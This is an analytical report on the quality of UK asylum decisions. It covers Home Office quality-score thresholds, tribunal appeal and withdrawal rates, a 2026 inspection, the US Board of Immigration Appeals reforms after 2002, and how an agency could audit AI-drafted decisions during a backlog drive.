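The National Audit Office reported that 42 percent of sampled decisions had significant or fail errors in the year to May 2025, while the Home Office's published figures class only about 6 percent of decisions as incorrect. Both figures come from the same scoring system. *A quick one from me on the stats*, a blog post about the published table, explains that the 42 percent covers QS3, QS4 and QS5, whereas the 6 percent covers only QS5.

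The inspectors' 3,040 decisions can produce either kind of figure:

| What counts as a failure | Scores | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome probably wrong, or a fail error on a special policy | QS5 | 186 | 6% |
| Any fail error | QS4 and QS5 | 723 | 24% |
| Any significant or fail error | QS3 to QS5 | 1,410 | 46% |

The 42 percent figure covers the twelve months to May, while the 6 percent figure covers financial years, and the teams included may also differ. These differences have a small effect compared with that of the threshold. A reader who sees 42 percent one year and 6 percent the next might think that quality had greatly improved, when the department had only changed the threshold between pass and fail.

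The Home Office changed its threshold for counting a decision as correct. In February 2026, Norris told Parliament that the department had delayed the 2024/25 figures while it reviewed its "methodology and thresholds". When publication resumed, decisions scored QS3 and QS4 counted as correct, although the department sends them back to the caseworker to be corrected. ICIBI had warned that the planned label, "correct decisions with errors", could increase the proportion of poor decisions that count as correct.

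The new format is better in one respect, because the department used to publish a single percentage and now publishes all five scores. Anyone can add up QS3 to QS5 to recover the stricter measure, and an auditor should do this before comparing the new figures with earlier years.

A smaller check inside the department casts doubt on even the 6 percent. In August and September 2025, its Chief Casework Team read 47 of 348 grants and found that 37 (79 percent, with a range of roughly 65 to 88 percent) had too little evidence to support a decision and were therefore likely to be incorrect. The 348 can't have been all the grants in that period, since the Home Office was granting protection or other leave to more than 50,000 people a year. If managers picked them because something looked wrong, the result is weak evidence about other grants. A person whose file has too little evidence may still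 be a refugee. But an assessor could score such a grant as "probably correct", so the routine checks may be missing wrongful grants, which nobody appeals.

### The tribunal's results

Judges allowed 39.5 percent of the 14,117 asylum appeals they decided in 2025, according to ECRE's *AIDA country report on the United Kingdom*, and 39 percent of those they decided from April to June 2026, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

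These rates leave out the many appeals that end without a ruling. Withdrawals rose from 17 percent of completed appeals in early 2025 to 42 percent in the last quarter. ECRE reports that in the vast majority of withdrawals, the Home Office withdrew its own refusal, either to grant the claim or to decide it again. A Home Office unit reviews a limited number of refusals before they reach a judge. Of the refusals it withdrew in 2024, 74 percent were incorrect or partly flawed.

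The tribunal's 39 percent and the Home Office's 6 percent have different denominators. The Home Office's quality scores cover both grants and refusals, while the tribunal normally hears only refusals that applicants appeal. Conditions in the applicant's country may also have changed by the time a judge decides.

By a rough calculation, the two are closer together. About 68 percent of people refused in 2024/25 appealed, according to provisional Home Office data. Of the appeals completed between July and September 2025, judges decided 49 percent and 37 percent were withdrawn. If 100 people were refused, 68 of them appealed, and their appeals ended in the same proportions, judges would decide about 33 appeals and allow 13. Another 25 would be withdrawn, mostly by the Home Office.

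Refusals made up about 55 percent of decisions in the year to September 2025. If every QS5 decision were a refusal, about 11 percent of refusals would count as probably wrong, not far below the 13 percent that judges overturn. So the judges' rulings alone don't prove that the 6 percent QS5 rate is wrong. The withdrawals are harder to explain, because the department chose not to defend those refusals. If half of the 25 withdrawn refusals had the wrong outcome, the total would be about 25 in 100, more than double the 11 percent maximum implied by the quality scores.

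Final outcomes also suggest that many refusals are later overturned. For claims made in each year from 2007 to 2022, the share granted was 8 to 29 percentage points higher after appeals and reconsiderations than at the initial decision, according to the government's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?*.

Meanwhile, the backlog shifted to appeals. The number of open asylum appeals rose from 6,319 in June 2022 to 87,450 in March 2026, according to *How many people are in the UK asylum system*. Worse decisions explain part of the rise, but the Home Office also decided more claims and granted a smaller share of them, down from 76 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in the year to September 2025, so many more people had a refusal to appeal. Asylum appeals completed in spring 2026 had taken 72 weeks on average, so someone wrongly refused after a quick first decision could easily wait longer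 in total than under the old system.

### The 2026 inspection

John Tuckett, the chief inspector, published his findings in June 2026. His inspectors had read 102 files on claims decided between January 2024 and June 2025 (48 refusals, 33 grants and 21 withdrawals). They did not score these files, so the report's percentages are recalculated from the Home Office's scores and are not an independent error rate. They also found that some caseworkers had told applicants to keep their answers short, or had failed to explore facts that mattered to the claim.

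Eleven of the 102 claims had gone through a shortened process for granting asylum that the Home Office said it was not using. Many of these files had no note explaining the decision. The department replied that staff had recorded the reasons elsewhere in the case system. An auditor should therefore ask about every place where officials can record reasons before marking them as missing.

Inspectors also surveyed caseworkers, and 252 answered the main questions:

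| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What do senior managers prioritise? | Quantity 84%, quality 2%, both 11% |
| Are casework targets at the right level? | Agree 5%, disagree 86% |
| Has training equipped you to write refusals? | Agree 26%, disagree 60% |
| How long do you want to stay? | Under a year, or leave at once, 70% |

About one caseworker in nine replied, and unhappy staff had more reason to reply. If none of the caseworkers who didn't reply thought that managers put quantity first, only about 10 percent of all caseworkers would hold that view. But the complaint fits the department's decision in July 2025 to raise its productivity targets while none of the main units was meeting its quality target. Senior managers told inspectors that they valued quantity and quality equally.

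Fifteen percent of the caseworkers said they had used AI tools other than the two named in the survey. Inspectors found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, though the department doesn't permit Copilot for this work. Managers said they had dealt with this misuse. An agency that compares decisions made with and without its official AI tool may therefore have unofficial AI drafts in both groups.

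Caseworkers received patchy feedback. Since moving to a new case system, the Home Office had been unable to tell its asylum units the results of appeals against their decisions, apart from some local workarounds. A caseworker might therefore never learn that a refusal had been overturned. Caseworkers also said they got inconsistent advice from the technical specialists who check their decisions.

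Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the specialists' own work, but several units had stopped doing so. Where these checks took place, 38 percent of 258 decisions were satisfactory, compared with 54 percent in the routine sample. If the senior caseworkers chose decisions at random, the specialists were probably marking too leniently. But the senior caseworkers may have picked doubtful cases, which would also lower the figure.

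The department had improved in some ways since the earlier inspections. It now samples interviews routinely, and the share it scores as satisfactory rose from 58 percent in 2024/25 to 64 percent in the year to October 2025. It adopted a quality improvement plan in March 2025 and changed its recruitment that May. Staff turnover, which had reached 42 percent a year, had fallen to 22 percent by December 2025, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a Home Office letter.

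But ICIBI found the same "relentless" focus on productivity that it had criticised in 2021 and 2023, and decisions were still worse than in 2019 and 2020. Inspectors had first recommended in 2021 that the department publish a standard for how long a claim should take, and it had still not done so.

The Home Office said in its *Response to an inspection of asylum casework* (2024) that it had sped up decisions "whilst maintaining the integrity of the system". It was less defensive in 2026, when it accepted all three of Tuckett's recommendations in full, according to EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*. Tuckett recommended ending the "us and them" culture between managers and staff, giving quality a place alongside productivity, and building feedback into the work. None of the recommendations sets a date for reaching 75 percent.

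### The US Board of Immigration Appeals after 2002

In 2002, US Attorney General John Ashcroft tried to reduce an earlier backlog of immigration appeals by changing the rules of the Board of Immigration Appeals so that a single member, rather than a panel of three, decided most cases. A member who thought that the immigration judge had reached the right result and that any errors were harmless could issue an "affirmance without opinion", a standard order of a few lines that upheld the result without necessarily approving the judge's reasons.

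The Board of Immigration Appeals issued roughly 32,000 decisions in fiscal year 2001 and about 48,000 two years later. The share challenged in federal court rose from about 5 percent to about 25 percent, according to *Why Are So Many People Challenging Board of Immigration Appeals Decisions in Federal Court?* (2005) by Palmer, Yale-Loehr and Cronin. If the share had stayed at 5 percent, the extra decisions would have raised the number of challenges from about 1,600 to 2,400 a year, but the courts received about 12,000.

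Some judges were appalled by the decisions they reviewed. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), the federal appeals court in Chicago noted that it had reversed the Board in whole or part in 40 percent of the 136 cases it had decided on their merits in a year. The reversal rate in other civil cases against the government was 18 percent. Some other appeals courts sent back a much smaller share of the Board's cases.

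The faster procedure almost certainly sent more cases to court, because the share challenged rose along with the number decided. It is harder to show that speed made the Board's decisions worse, because Ashcroft also cut the number of Board members, and those who left had tended to rule for immigrants more often than those who stayed. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that asylum seekers' success rate at the Board fell by more than half between 2001 and 2005. That gave more people a reason to go to court. Some may also have gone to delay deportation, since the Board no longer took as long.

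Like an AI draft signed unchanged, an affirmance without opinion looks identical whether the member spent three hours on the file or three minutes.

In February 2026, the Justice Department issued a rule meant to restrict appeals much further. It shortened the deadline for most appeals from 30 days to 10 and made dismissal the default unless a majority of the Board's permanent members voted to hear the case. Opponents challenged the rule in court, so an auditor should check which parts are in effect. Under such a rule, an auditor could infer almost nothing about the quality of immigration judges' decisions from a low reversal rate, because the Board would dismiss most appeals without examining their merits.

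At US Citizenship and Immigration Services, a supervisor reviews every asylum officer's decision before it goes out, mainly to check that it is legally sound rather than to decide the claim again. This covers far more cases than a 2 percent sample, but *Refugee Roulette* still found that officers in the same office granted asylum at very different rates to people from the same country. The agency does not appear to have published how many errors its supervisors catch.

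### Adding AI drafts during a backlog drive

An agency is most likely to want AI drafts when it has a backlog, which is also when managers are tempted to move auditors into casework. It should put the auditors under a manager who has no output target, and forbid their transfer until the drive to clear the backlog is over. This need not cost much. Three auditors who each read five files a day can cover about 300 a month, enough to estimate the share of faulty decisions with a margin of error under six percentage points, even if half are faulty. The agency should audit more files when it hires many new reviewers.

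The agency should also decide what counts as an error before it sees any results, and keep that standard throughout the drive. Otherwise AI drafts could improve the score without improving the outcomes. Suppose an AI system writes such thorough reasons that every QS3 decision in the inspectors' 2025 sample becomes a QS1, and the rest stay the same. The satisfactory share would rise from 54 to 76 percent, and the Home Office would meet its target for the first time in years. But 24 percent of decisions would still have a fail error, and as many people as before would get the wrong outcome. Separate limits for QS5, all fail errors and all unsatisfactory decisions would prevent this.

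Auditors also need a baseline of decisions made without AI. In the Home Office's 2024 trial of AI interview summaries, checkers found a similar proportion of decisions acceptable with and without the tool. At the time, only about half of the department's ordinary decisions were satisfactory. An agency can match that baseline and still make many bad decisions, so it should require AI-assisted decisions to meet a fixed standard as well as to be no worse than unassisted ones.

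Finally, the agency should publish details of the sample, not just a percentage. For each month, outsiders need the number of sampled decisions at each score, broken down by outcome (grant, refusal or withdrawal) and by whether the case had an AI draft. They also need to know how staff chose the files and which teams were left out. With this information, the inspectors could have found out why they got 54 percent and the Home Office got 62. The agency can release these counts without identifying any applicant. It should also announce in advance what result would make it pause the AI system, because managers will find reasons to keep using it once the backlog is falling.
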